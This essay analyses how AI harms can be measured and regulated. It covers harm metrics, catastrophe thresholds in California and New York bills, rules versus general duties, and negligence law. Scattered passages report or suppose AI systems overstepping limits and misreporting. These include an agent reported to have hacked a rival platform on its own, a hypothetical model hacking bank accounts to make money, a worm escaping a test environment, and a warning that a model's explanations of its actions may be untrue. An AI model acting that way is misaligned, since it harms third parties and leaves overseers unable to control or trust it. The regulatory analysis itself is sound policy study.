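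Loss of public trust is hard to include in a sum of harms because it has no established price. Leaving it out has the same effect as valuing it at zero. An economist could ask people what they would pay to keep trusting the courts, but most have never considered the question, and those who already distrust the courts might offer nothing.

Expected loss also does not show how a harm is spread across people. Most people object more to a policy certain to injure one named person than to one that gives each of a thousand people a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same injury, even though the expected harm is the same.

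A composite index avoids pricing harms in dollars by grading each one, say from 1 to 5, and adding up the grades. Suppose release X scores 5 for deaths and 1 for privacy, a total of 6, while release Y scores 3 and 4, a total of 7, so Y looks worse. Renaming the top grade 10 keeps the grades in the same order, but X now totals 11 and looks worse. The grades only rank severity, but adding them treats each step as the same size. Giving the harms different weights again sets an exchange rate between them, and whoever picks the weights decides which release looks worse.

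Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, examined this problem for risks to rights, using the first draft of the European Union's AI Act. They argue that before anyone can score a system for fairness or human dignity, someone must choose among competing ideas of what fairness or dignity requires. Adding the scores and deciding how much risk is acceptable require similar choices. The draft spread these choices among different actors, and Orwat and colleagues warn that choices made this way can lack democratic legitimacy.

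### Whether a common scale exists

These difficulties might only show that the right scale is hard to find. A stronger claim is that the harms are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. The argument runs:

1. On a common scale, one of two harms is worse than the other, or they are equally bad.
2. If two harms are equally bad, making one of them slightly worse makes it the worse of the two.
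3. For some pairs of AI harms, neither is worse than the other, and this remains true when one of them gets slightly worse.
4. So the two harms in such a pair are not equally bad either.
5. So no common scale ranks them.

The philosopher Joseph Raz used a test of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose that, in the invented release, neither the $200 million loss in (B) nor the damage to trust in (C) seems worse than the other. If they were exactly equal, raising the loss to $201 million would make (B) worse than (C), and it plainly doesn't.

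The argument depends most on its third premise. An opponent can say that one harm is worse and we don't know which, as with two people of nearly the same height seen from far away. With heights, though, we know what measurement would end the doubt. We could know every fact about the firms' losses and about people's trust in the courts and still not know how to compare them. "Worse" may also be vague here, so that the pair has no definite answer. That would not help a regulator much, since it leaves a range of exchange rates, none of them wrong. Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, disputes the first premise. She thinks two options can be "on a par", which is different from one being better, worse or equal to the other. If she is right, people can compare (B) with (C), but not by giving each a number.

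One objection is that every decision implies a trade-off anyway. If the developer spends $10 million to halve (A) for a year, it prevents 0.05 expected deaths and has in effect paid $200 million per death prevented. If it won't spend the same sum to protect public trust, it has in effect valued that protection at no more than $10 million. These trade-offs remain even if the developer doesn't write the figures down, and ignoring them can lead to more deaths. If one precaution prevents a death for $50 million and another prevents a death for $1 million, a developer that never compares them will not notice that moving $50 million from the first to the second would prevent fifty deaths instead of one.

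The objection has a mathematical version. If a developer can mix its options freely, every option that no other option beats on all counts is the best under some weighting of the harms. A developer that chooses sensibly therefore always behaves as though it had a common scale.

One reply is that a choice reveals much less than the objection claims. Someone who pays $3 million to protect public trust shows that it was worth at least $3 million to her, but not that she would refuse to pay $4 million or that she had any figure in mind. The mathematical result has the same limit. It produces weights for whichever sensible option the developer picks, and would have produced different weights for a different option. Because the weights can be worked out only after the choice, the developer cannot use them to make it.

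The example of the two precautions is harder to answer, and I see no good reason to reject it for cases like its own, which compare deaths with deaths. Where harms share a unit, a developer should count them in that unit and spend its money where it prevents the most harm. But the example doesn't show how to weigh deaths against a loss of public trust.

Drafters of safety obligations do not have to settle whether a true exchange rate between harms exists. Even if one does, legislators, developers and the people at risk disagree about what it is, and nobody has a measurement that would persuade the others. The objection does support requiring developers to state the trade-offs they make, so that others can dispute them.

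### Deciding without a common scale

Some options can be rejected without any exchange rate between harms. Suppose the hypothetical developer could screen requests about biology at trivial cost, cutting (A) from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 and leaving the other three lines unchanged. Releasing the model without the screen would then be worse on (A) and no better on the other three, so the developer can reject that option however it values trust or future people.

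This method often leaves more than one option. Suppose that a six-month delay would lower (A) and (D) but cost small firms another $60 million, because they would wait longer for a tool that protects them from fraud. The delay is better on two counts and worse on one, so the method rules out neither plan. A fair comparison also has to include the benefits of release, and then few plans will be worse than another on every count.

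A legislature can rule out more options by setting a separate limit for each harm, in that harm's own terms. It might forbid any release with more than a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths, and cap the expected loss to small firms at $300 million. For public trust, which has no figure, it could require a procedure instead, such as a published opinion from the court service before release. A release that fails to meet one of these limits would then be barred, however well it does on the others.

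Germany recently moved in the opposite direction. Its climate statute used to set binding targets for separate sectors, such as energy, transport and buildings. Greipl and Hugo report that a 2024 amendment dropped these and kept only the overall target, so extra cuts in energy can now make up for missing cuts in transport. This is at least defensible for carbon, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever sector emits it. The harms of advanced AI don't offset each other in this way, since a fall in cyberattacks would not help the victims of a pathogen.

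Setting a separate limit for each harm also has drawbacks. Whoever sets the limits still makes trade-offs, though in public and one at a time. A developer that is under a limit has little reason to reduce that harm further. And if every option breaks some limit, including withholding a model that hospitals need, the limits don't settle what to do, and somebody has to decide which one may be broken.

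### Two attempts to measure harm formally

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm as a shortfall from a default, meaning the outcome a person could reasonably expect. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for that person. If an action caused outcome *o* where another action would have led to *o*′, the harm relative to that alternative is

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)),

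where *u* is the utility and *d* the default. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. In their example, a restaurant bill comes to $100 and the customary tip is 20%, so the default is 0.20. Alice has only $5 on her and leaves $1. The waiter could have had 0.05 and got 0.01, so she harmed him by 0.04. Had she left all $5, she would not have harmed him, although he would still have received less than the customary tip.

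A medical example shows that the amount of harm depends on what a treatment is compared with. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, yet doctors favor Treatment 1. Under an earlier method, which compares each treatment with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and take a cure as the default. By their method, Treatment 2 harms 20%, everyone it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of those.

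Both methods reach the doctors' conclusion, but they give different amounts because they use different baselines. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a hospital that turns everyone away harms nobody. Similarly, a developer that withholds a useful medical AI model harms no one if the baseline is the world without the model, but it may harm thousands if the baseline is that patients get the best care available.

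Adding up harm across people requires more choices. Beckers and colleagues show that summing everyone's expected harm can give answers that most people reject. They therefore allow a weighting function that changes how much each probability counts. In an example about driverless cars, they give zero weight to a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of a fatal crash, because drivers ignore that risk in practice. They also allow a fixed penalty when the average harm to an identified group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin.

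The weighting function helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People seem to think that one early death is worse than five million headaches, that five million headaches are worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, and that those five million risks are worse than one early death. These judgments form a cycle, so no single scale can fit all three. Beckers and colleagues reply that the risk is not the same in the two comparisons that involve it. Norcross illustrates the first with people driving to buy headache tablets, a familiar risk that they ignore, and the second with poison gas, a frightening risk that they exaggerate.

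This is a convincing account of how people react, but it is risky as a guide for regulators because the weights alone could determine the decision on the invented release. The chance of (D) is 1 in 1,000,000, close to the chance that the driving example sets to zero, and a weight of zero would remove $80 billion of expected loss from the calculation. People's reactions can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose. The formula makes the value judgments explicit, because the user must supply the default, the weights, the groups and the penalty, but it cannot include public trust until someone assigns it a utility.

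Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, take a different approach and start from records of past harm. They used 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that grades each incident from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm, with separate grades for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. The grades only rank incidents, so Giudici and colleagues count how many incidents fall at each grade instead of adding the grades up.

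The method then measures concentration, or how unevenly the incidents are spread over the grades. Economists use a Lorenz curve to show how unevenly a country's income is spread, and summarize it with the Gini index. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. For each type of harm, the data form a table with a row for each grade from 1 to 5 and columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The method takes every possible selection of rows and calculates its share of each column's total. The three shares for each selection are the coordinates of a point, and the zonoid is the smallest convex solid that contains all the points. Two indices based on the Gini index then summarize the concentration.

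The results conflict with those of a simpler score, which is calculated from one column at a time and rises as more incidents have high grades.

| Type of harm | Direct severity score | Joint concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 (highest of ten) | 0.359 (lowest of ten) |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 (lowest of ten) | 0.461 (highest of ten) |

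Environmental harm comes first because AI incidents have rarely done much damage to the environment. Its concentration index is 0.461, and the index would be 0.462 if all 1,498 incidents had the same grade in all three columns. Together with its low severity score, this means that nearly every incident received the same low grade for environmental harm.

Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, more frequent harm or more people affected, but they suggest that the types at the top may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. The index gives little reason to examine environmental harm more closely. Any index of past incidents can also provide little information about (D), which has never happened.

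### When a measure becomes a target

Even a good measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control. A measure is useful because it usually tracks something that matters. Once a reward depends on the measure, people look for the easiest way to improve it, which may not improve what matters. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of meeting the target.

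Suppose a regulator judges models by how often they refuse 500 dangerous questions about biology. At first the refusal rate gives some indication of how hard it is to get help with a weapon. Then developers train their models on similar questions, and the rate climbs to 99%, but a user who splits his question into five innocent parts still gets the answer. Counting incidents is no more reliable, because a developer can lower the count by searching for incidents less thoroughly.

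A single number for all harms makes this worse, because a developer would improve whichever part of the index was easiest to improve and ignore (C), which has no entry. A regulator can slow the process by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. It can also investigate bad scores without treating good ones as proof of safety.

### How statutes define catastrophe

Legislators have had to define the harms they most want to prevent, and in California and New York they have mostly done so by deaths and financial damage.

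| Text | People | Money | Kinds of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident involving expert-level help with such weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or escape from control |
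| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Such weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Closely follows SB 53 |

Setting people and money side by side suggests an exchange rate. Dividing SB 53's $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million each, and the first version of the RAISE Act gives $10 million. Nothing indicates that the legislators meant either figure as the price of a life. The number of people and the dollar amount are separate limits joined by "or", so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither test in SB 53. A common scale handles this case better because it adds the two harms together. At $10 million per life, the incident would come to $1.3 billion,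 compared with $500 million for 50 deaths and no other damage.

SB 1047's last category, a general duty in a list of rules, would have covered some of the harms that the others leave out. But applying the phrase "comparable severity" would have meant comparing a new kind of harm with mass casualties, and the bill gave no scale for doing so.

In the invented release, SB 53 covers 1,000 deaths from a pathogen if the model gave expert-level help, and it also lists escape from control. It leaves out the small firms' $200 million, which is below the law's threshold and doesn't come from a single incident. It also leaves out public trust, a false-message campaign that swings an election, widespread discrimination, and the loss of privacy, unless they also lead to deaths or property damage on the required scale in an incident of a listed kind. The developer could therefore assess every catastrophic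 risk in SB 53's definition without looking at (B) or (C). The European Union's definition of systemic risk is broader, since it includes fundamental rights and society as a whole, but it sets no figure for how much damage to either is enough.

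## Rules and general duties: what precision costs

The last category in California's SB 1047, other grave harms of "comparable severity", would have taken the legislature almost no work to write. Someone would have had to work out what it meant later, when a harm arose that the bill didn't list. In a 1992 article, Kaplow examines when it costs less to do that work in advance.

### Kaplow's cost analysis

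Kaplow counts the costs of a legal command at three points: when officials write it, when people work out what it requires of them, and when a judge or regulator applies it to their conduct. Most of the cost of a rule comes at the start, because officials have to study the problem and decide what to require before anyone acts. A general duty is cheap to write, but lawyers then have to predict how a court would apply it, and courts have to decide what it requires in each case.

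Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends mostly on how often it will be used. Thousands of drivers pass the same bend every day, so it is worth studying the bend once and putting up a speed limit. Officials will probably waste their effort if they write a rule for a situation that may never arise or that differs each time.

Suppose there are two laws on testing models before release, one a rule and the other a general duty. The rule costs $20 million to write, because officials must commission research and consult developers, and $0.1 million each time somebody applies it. The general duty costs $2 million to write and $1 million per use, mostly for lawyers and experts. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 20 + 0.1*n* million dollars and the general duty 2 + *n* million. The totals are equal when 0.9*n* = 18, or after 20 uses.

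| Uses | Rule | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $21 million | $12 million |
| 20 | $22 million | $22 million |
| 40 | $24 million | $42 million |
| 100 | $30 million | $102 million |

Ten developers with two releases a year reach 20 uses in one year, and from then on the rule saves $18 million a year. But if the rule is obsolete after six months, it will have been used only ten times and cost $9 million more than the general duty. Writing a new rule from scratch every six months would never pay, because ten uses save only $9 million. Revising the existing rule might pay if each revision cost less than a new rule. At $5 million per revision, the rule would have cost $39 million by the end of the second year, compared with $42 million for the general duty.

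The result depends on how the cost of a general duty changes over time. Developers can learn from each published decision what the duty requires, so it can slowly become something like a rule. If the cost per use fell to $0.3 million after the first five decisions, the rule would need 73 uses to break even instead of 20. In AI, though, a decision about last year's model may offer little guidance on this year's. The result also depends on what counts as a use. If a developer has to apply the law to every update and not just to its two big releases, uses will add up much faster.

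These sums leave out harm, which the law is meant to reduce. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out more cheaply what it requires. A developer that cannot tell how much testing is enough may do too little, or waste months on too much. But greater compliance favors the rule only if the rule is a good one. Suppose the prescribed test misses some dangers, so that the average release does $0.9 million more harm under the rule than under the general duty. That extra harm cancels the whole saving per use, so the rule never breaks even.

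### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and box-ticking

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it misses harmful conduct. A 70 mph speed limit prohibits driving at 75 on an empty motorway but permits 69 in thick fog. Similarly, a ban on models that answer questions about growing viruses would deny help to a vaccine laboratory but allow models that give instructions for making a bacterial toxin.

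Precise wording also lets a company satisfy the text of a rule while ignoring its purpose. A developer that must test its model "before release" could tick the box by testing an early version, then spend another month making the model more capable. A company can also commit fraud to pass a required test. Schuett and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them.

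Schuett and colleagues give general duties too much credit when they consider them mostly free of over- and under-inclusion. Rules can be as detailed as officials are willing to make them, and some motorways already have electronic signs that change the speed limit with the traffic and weather. General duties also go wrong in practice, because developers misjudge how a court will rule. A nervous developer withholds a harmless model, or a reckless one releases a dangerous model, even though the text of the duty fits both cases.

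### Black's seven paradoxes

Shortly before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) tried regulating banks and insurers more through general duties, such as treating customers fairly, and less through detailed rules. It called this principles-based regulation. In 2007 the US Treasury Secretary and a European commissioner both praised the idea. A year later, after the run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock, the approach had lost much of its appeal.

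Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) separates what is in the rulebook from how the regulator behaves. A regime is "formal" if the rulebook contains general duties, "substantive" if the regulator works that way in practice, and "full" if both are true. It is "polycentric" if outsiders also help to decide what the duties mean. British Columbia's regime was substantive but not formal, because the province passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 and never brought it into force, but its regulator adopted the approach anyway. An AI statute that required reasonable care but gave nobody the job of supervising it would be only formal.

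Black then identifies seven paradoxes, each a benefit that can turn into its opposite:

- Interpretation. A general duty tells managers what the law is for, but leaves their lawyers unsure what it requires.
- Communication. Stating a purpose can help a regulator and a firm to understand each other, but broad wording can also get in the way.
- Compliance. Firms are free to find new ways to comply, but if they don't know what the regulator will accept, they play safe.
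- Enforcement. Regulators can act against conduct that nobody foresaw, but may become timid, especially when politicians give them little support.
- Internal management. The approach gives firms' compliance departments a larger role, which weak departments cannot handle.
- Ethics. It can encourage a firm to care about doing right, but it also makes the firm rank its duties by risk, which can stunt that culture.
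- Trust. It can build trust between regulator and firm, but does not work unless some trust is already there.

The compliance paradox is a particular worry for AI. If a regulator approves one developer's safety framework, the other developers have good reason to copy it, and any weakness in it spreads to all of them. The trust paradox makes the British experience hard to apply elsewhere. The FSA had extensive enforcement powers and rarely needed the courts, but Black thinks the approach could work in the United States only if people there sued less.

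The crisis did not vindicate detailed rules either. In the abstract of *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2010) concedes that principles-based regulation had taken "a severe battering" but adds that detailed rules "did not fare much better". Even when the FSA was most enthusiastic about principles, its handbook ran to several thousand pages. Black recommends using detailed rules to support the general duties in some areas, and general duties to catch firms that exploit gaps between the rules.

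### General duties first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers start frontier AI regulation with general duties, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and make it more specific over time. They would also keep most technical standards loose for now, because a premature standard can be as harmful as a premature statute.

The proposal depends on close oversight. Regulators would need powers to demand information, investigate, and correct practices that violate the duties. They might require a safety case before each new system goes into use, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent testers would examine the models, and auditors would check whether developers had followed their own safety policies. Governments would urgently hire and train people who could judge a safety case without outside help. As good practice became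 clearer, regulators would turn more of the duties into rules. All this would apply only to frontier developers.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with specific requirements, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and seemed too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards general duties. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas in AI the companies know more than the regulators.

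To decide how detailed a requirement should be, they ask how well the risk is understood, whether people know what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They then consider whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023.

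| Practice | Detail for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Low | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, including simulated attacks | Low | Methods change quickly, and each developer knows best how to test its own model |
| Reporting information about models | High | Governments know fairly well what to ask for |
| Security, including protection of model weights | Medium | The field is young, but national security experts have relevant knowledge |
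| Channels for reporting flaws | High for ordinary software, lower for models | Software companies already run such schemes, but flaws in models can be hard to fix |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly high | Developers can adapt existing technical standards |
| Research on AI risks | Low | Experts disagree about priorities and methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | The best techniques will probably change |
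| Checks on training data | Low | Nobody knows the full range of problems that data can cause |

Schuett and colleagues call their framework coarse and are unsure about many of the exact placements. But the pattern is plausible and fits Kaplow's analysis. Every developer has to report much the same facts at every release, so a rule on reporting applies often and goes out of date slowly. Tests for dangerous capabilities change with each generation of models, and unfortunately they are also what a developer most needs when deciding whether to release. In the invented release decision, a rule could require the developer to report all four harms on a standard form, but someone would still have to judge whether its safeguards against a pathogen were good enough.

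### Seven assumptions, tested in 2026

Schuett and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions behind their proposal. They accept that a regime with more rules might be better if any assumption is wrong.

1. *People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.* This still holds, and AI agents have made it worse. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the means, so its actions can be unexpected. In July 2026 *The Times* reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

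2. *Many safety practices are new.* This is still largely true. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, review the law as of August 2026 and note that the working of the European Union's AI Act still depends on the completion of technical standards. The Act had entered into force two years earlier.

3. *Frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices.* They have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers. But Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows what the model is for, and neither knows both. A bank may be better placed than the developer to invent a safeguard for an agent that makes payments.

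4. *Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.* The evidence for this has probably grown stronger. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI, short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for a binding federal law, so it has an interest in saying so. All three developers have also published blueprints for federal legislation, but a company can want a law and still want a weak one.

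5. *Regulators have little expertise or information.* This is less true than it was. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and by mid-2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was among the bodies assessing how far leading Chinese models lagged behind American ones. But the ability to test a model is not the same as the power to regulate it. Prabhakar and colleagues say that the AI Act needs adequate institutional capacity, but they assess what is on paper and do not measure whether the regulators have it. Even an expert regulator may not learn why an agent acted as it did, because, as Reed and colleagues warn, the explanation that a model gives need not be true.

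6. *Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.* This remains largely untested. It is easier to check a safety case than to invent the safeguards in it. But to decide that a system is safe enough, an official needs a view on how much safety is enough, and that is also one of the hardest parts of writing a rule.

7. *Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* Schuett and colleagues had in mind companies worth billions, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Prabhakar and colleagues report that several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, now work on frontier models, and that the leading Chinese systems trail the strongest closed American ones by only about three to eight months. If smaller companies reach the frontier, some will find an uncertain duty much harder to bear.

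The fourth assumption supports oversight but, as Schuett and colleagues admit, does not clearly support general duties. A company that cares little about safety will interpret a general duty to suit itself, but it will also look for loopholes in a rule. If developers have become less reliable and regulators are still not ready to supervise them, the first stage of the proposal is riskier than it looked in 2024. A government that cannot staff an expert regulator soon would do better with a few crude rules, such as mandatory outside testing, than with a general duty that nobody can check.

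### Competing proposals

ARI wants a "rules-based" federal framework that meets at least six conditions. Developers must not set the requirements alone. The government must have final authority, backed by penalties. Models must pass tests before release, and evaluation must continue afterwards. The framework must include a clear and fair procedure for restricting dangerous models. Someone independent must verify compliance, which at first means the government, because no private market for verification exists yet. Federal law should displace state law only narrowly, and only if the other conditions are met.

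ARI's proposal is closer to that of Schuett and colleagues than its label suggests. ARI's conditions also contain general duties, since someone must still decide which safeguards are "adequate" and which risks are "substantial". Both proposals want outside testing and a regulator that can overrule the developer. They differ mainly on timing. Schuett and colleagues would wait for good practice to emerge before fixing most of the details, while ARI thinks that statements of principle seldom make useful legislative text and wants government requirements now.

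*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a UK proposal, is closer to Schuett and colleagues' position. It recommends a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support. Britain had previously asked its existing regulators to apply a set of shared principles, each in its own sector, and to regulate the use of AI instead of the technology. The government had acknowledged in 2021 that different regulators might take inconsistent or contradictory approaches. A single regulator would avoid that problem, but it would also give one office a lot of discretion.

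Critics of vague law argue that this discretion favors large companies and the officials who apply the law. If it costs $3 million a year to pay people who can interpret a general duty and deal with the regulator, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion and 10% for one that takes in $30 million. A large company also knows the true cost of each precaution, and can exaggerate it if the duty depends on cost. Officials can be lenient with one developer and strict with another. Schuett and colleagues accept that general duties can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions.

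ARI gives a recent example of official discretion. It says that in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, which amounted to a licensing scheme. Whether or not those decisions were right, a developer could not have looked up beforehand what it had to do to pass, a problem lawyers call a lack of fair notice.

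The argument about large companies is weaker than the one about officials. Detailed rules, such as those in the FSA's handbook, also cost money to follow, and large companies can lobby for rules that match what they already do. A law can exempt small companies from its heavier duties, as SB 53 does through its revenue threshold.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring detailed procedures. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Prabhakar and colleagues report that a 2026 regulation revised the timetable for several of these obligations. Kaplow's cost of writing a rule therefore includes time as well as money, because a procedure does little good while companies wait for its details.

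Reed and colleagues raise the deeper objection that these rules assume someone in the company can foresee what the system will do and control it. They find that the AI Act, British rules on online content and financial services, and data protection law all rely on much the same cycle of identifying risks, installing safeguards, watching for failures and making improvements. An agent that picks its own methods and brings in other AI systems to help weakens both assumptions, and a company can complete every step without having anticipated what goes wrong. They suggest sharing responsibility along the supply chain, according to what each company knew and could have prevented. The research was funded by Microsoft, which both sells AI and builds products on other companies' models.

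This difficulty would remain if a general duty replaced the procedures. Under negligence law, a court would still have to decide what the company should have foreseen about an agent whose behavior surprised the people who built it.

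## Reasonable care

Even without a statute about AI, frontier developers in the United States already owe a duty of care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe it as a general duty to avoid harming other people or their property, owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The victim does not need a contract with the developer.

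### The four parts of negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. A person who sues for it normally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed her reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a sensible person would have taken in the circumstances.
- Causation: the lack of care led to the harm.
- Damage: she suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

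Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers testing a new model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The developer owed a duty of care to the machines' owners because they were foreseeably at risk, and the owners suffered property damage. If a reasonable developer would have used stronger containment, this one breached its duty. But the owners must also show that stronger containment would have stopped the worm, or their claim fails even if the developer was careless.

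The same duty of reasonable care applies when a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, or when a criminal uses a poorly safeguarded model to write a worm. No legislature had to list these cases, because the duty covers whatever risks are foreseeable at the time. When models gain a new dangerous ability, developers must take new precautions even if the law hasn't changed.

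The duty covers a much narrower range of resulting harms. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that negligence law protects people against purely financial loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. In the invented release decision, the families of the 1,000 people killed in (A) could sue, but many of the small firms in (B) probably could not. Nobody could sue over (D) if it killed everyone.

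Courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI companies have weakened that defense by warning about misuse themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues still expect states to disagree about liability for misuse, as they have over whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings.

### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo. Her bargee had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help while there was still time to pump her out. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of harm without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). A defendant who leaves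 out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* should be the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer has a duty to adopt it. It would break even at a reduction of 1 in 2,000.

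Now suppose the experts can say only that the reduction lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The formula then doesn't settle whether the developer must include the safeguard. At the low end, the safeguard saves $10 million and the developer may leave it out. At the high end, it saves $1 billion and leaving it out is plainly negligent.

A jury could average the two figures, weighting each by its chance of being right. If only these two extremes were possible, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard if the higher figure had a little more than a 4% chance of being right. The verdict would then depend on whether that chance was 2% or 10%, which no test of a model can establish.

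The burden includes losses to others as well as the developer's own spending. If the $50 million safeguard blocked $200 million worth of legitimate biology research, *B* would be $250 million, and the developer would not have to adopt the safeguard even if it reduced the probability of harm by 1 in 1,000.

*L* also has to be a single number, so the formula brings back the problems of pricing deaths and public trust. Negligence law can avoid some of these problems because juries rarely have to do the calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They can therefore decide that a developer was careless without agreeing on the price of a life.

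### When a whole industry omits a precaution

Under Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a developer could not avoid this calculation simply by doing what its competitors do. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Other tugs had heard a storm warning by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Hand assumed that tug owners did not generally supply receivers, but he still found the tugs unfit for the voyage because a receiver cost little and a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

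If every frontier developer omits the same precaution, each can still be negligent. Suppose none of them monitors its internal AI agents at night, and one agent does serious damage at 3 a.m. The victim could argue that monitoring was available and cheap compared with the risk. This matters more in AI than in shipping, because a handful of competing companies set the custom. If custom were a complete defense, they could lower the legal standard by all omitting the same precaution.

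According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that does less than its competitors therefore faces a serious risk of being found negligent, and matching them reduces that risk only somewhat.

Some writers want to give custom more weight. Ramakrishnan mentions two scholars who would hold AI developers to a professional standard like the one American courts apply to doctors, which depends largely on what other doctors do. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is wary of broad AI liability, suggests as one possible compromise that developers who meet industry best practices should be effectively safe from lawsuits. That would give developers fair notice of their duties. But it would also undo the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, and it seems premature while the best practice for the worst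 risks may still be inadequate.

### Reasonable care in California's SB 1047

California tried to write the duty into an AI statute in 2024. An early version of SB 1047 would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, but August amendments changed this to "reasonable care". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

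Before training such a model, a developer had to adopt a written safety protocol. Its protections had to be enough, if they worked, to meet the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards. The bill also banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This ban went further than the duty of care because a developer could take reasonable care and still have a model too dangerous to release.

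The bill listed four considerations for judging care:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

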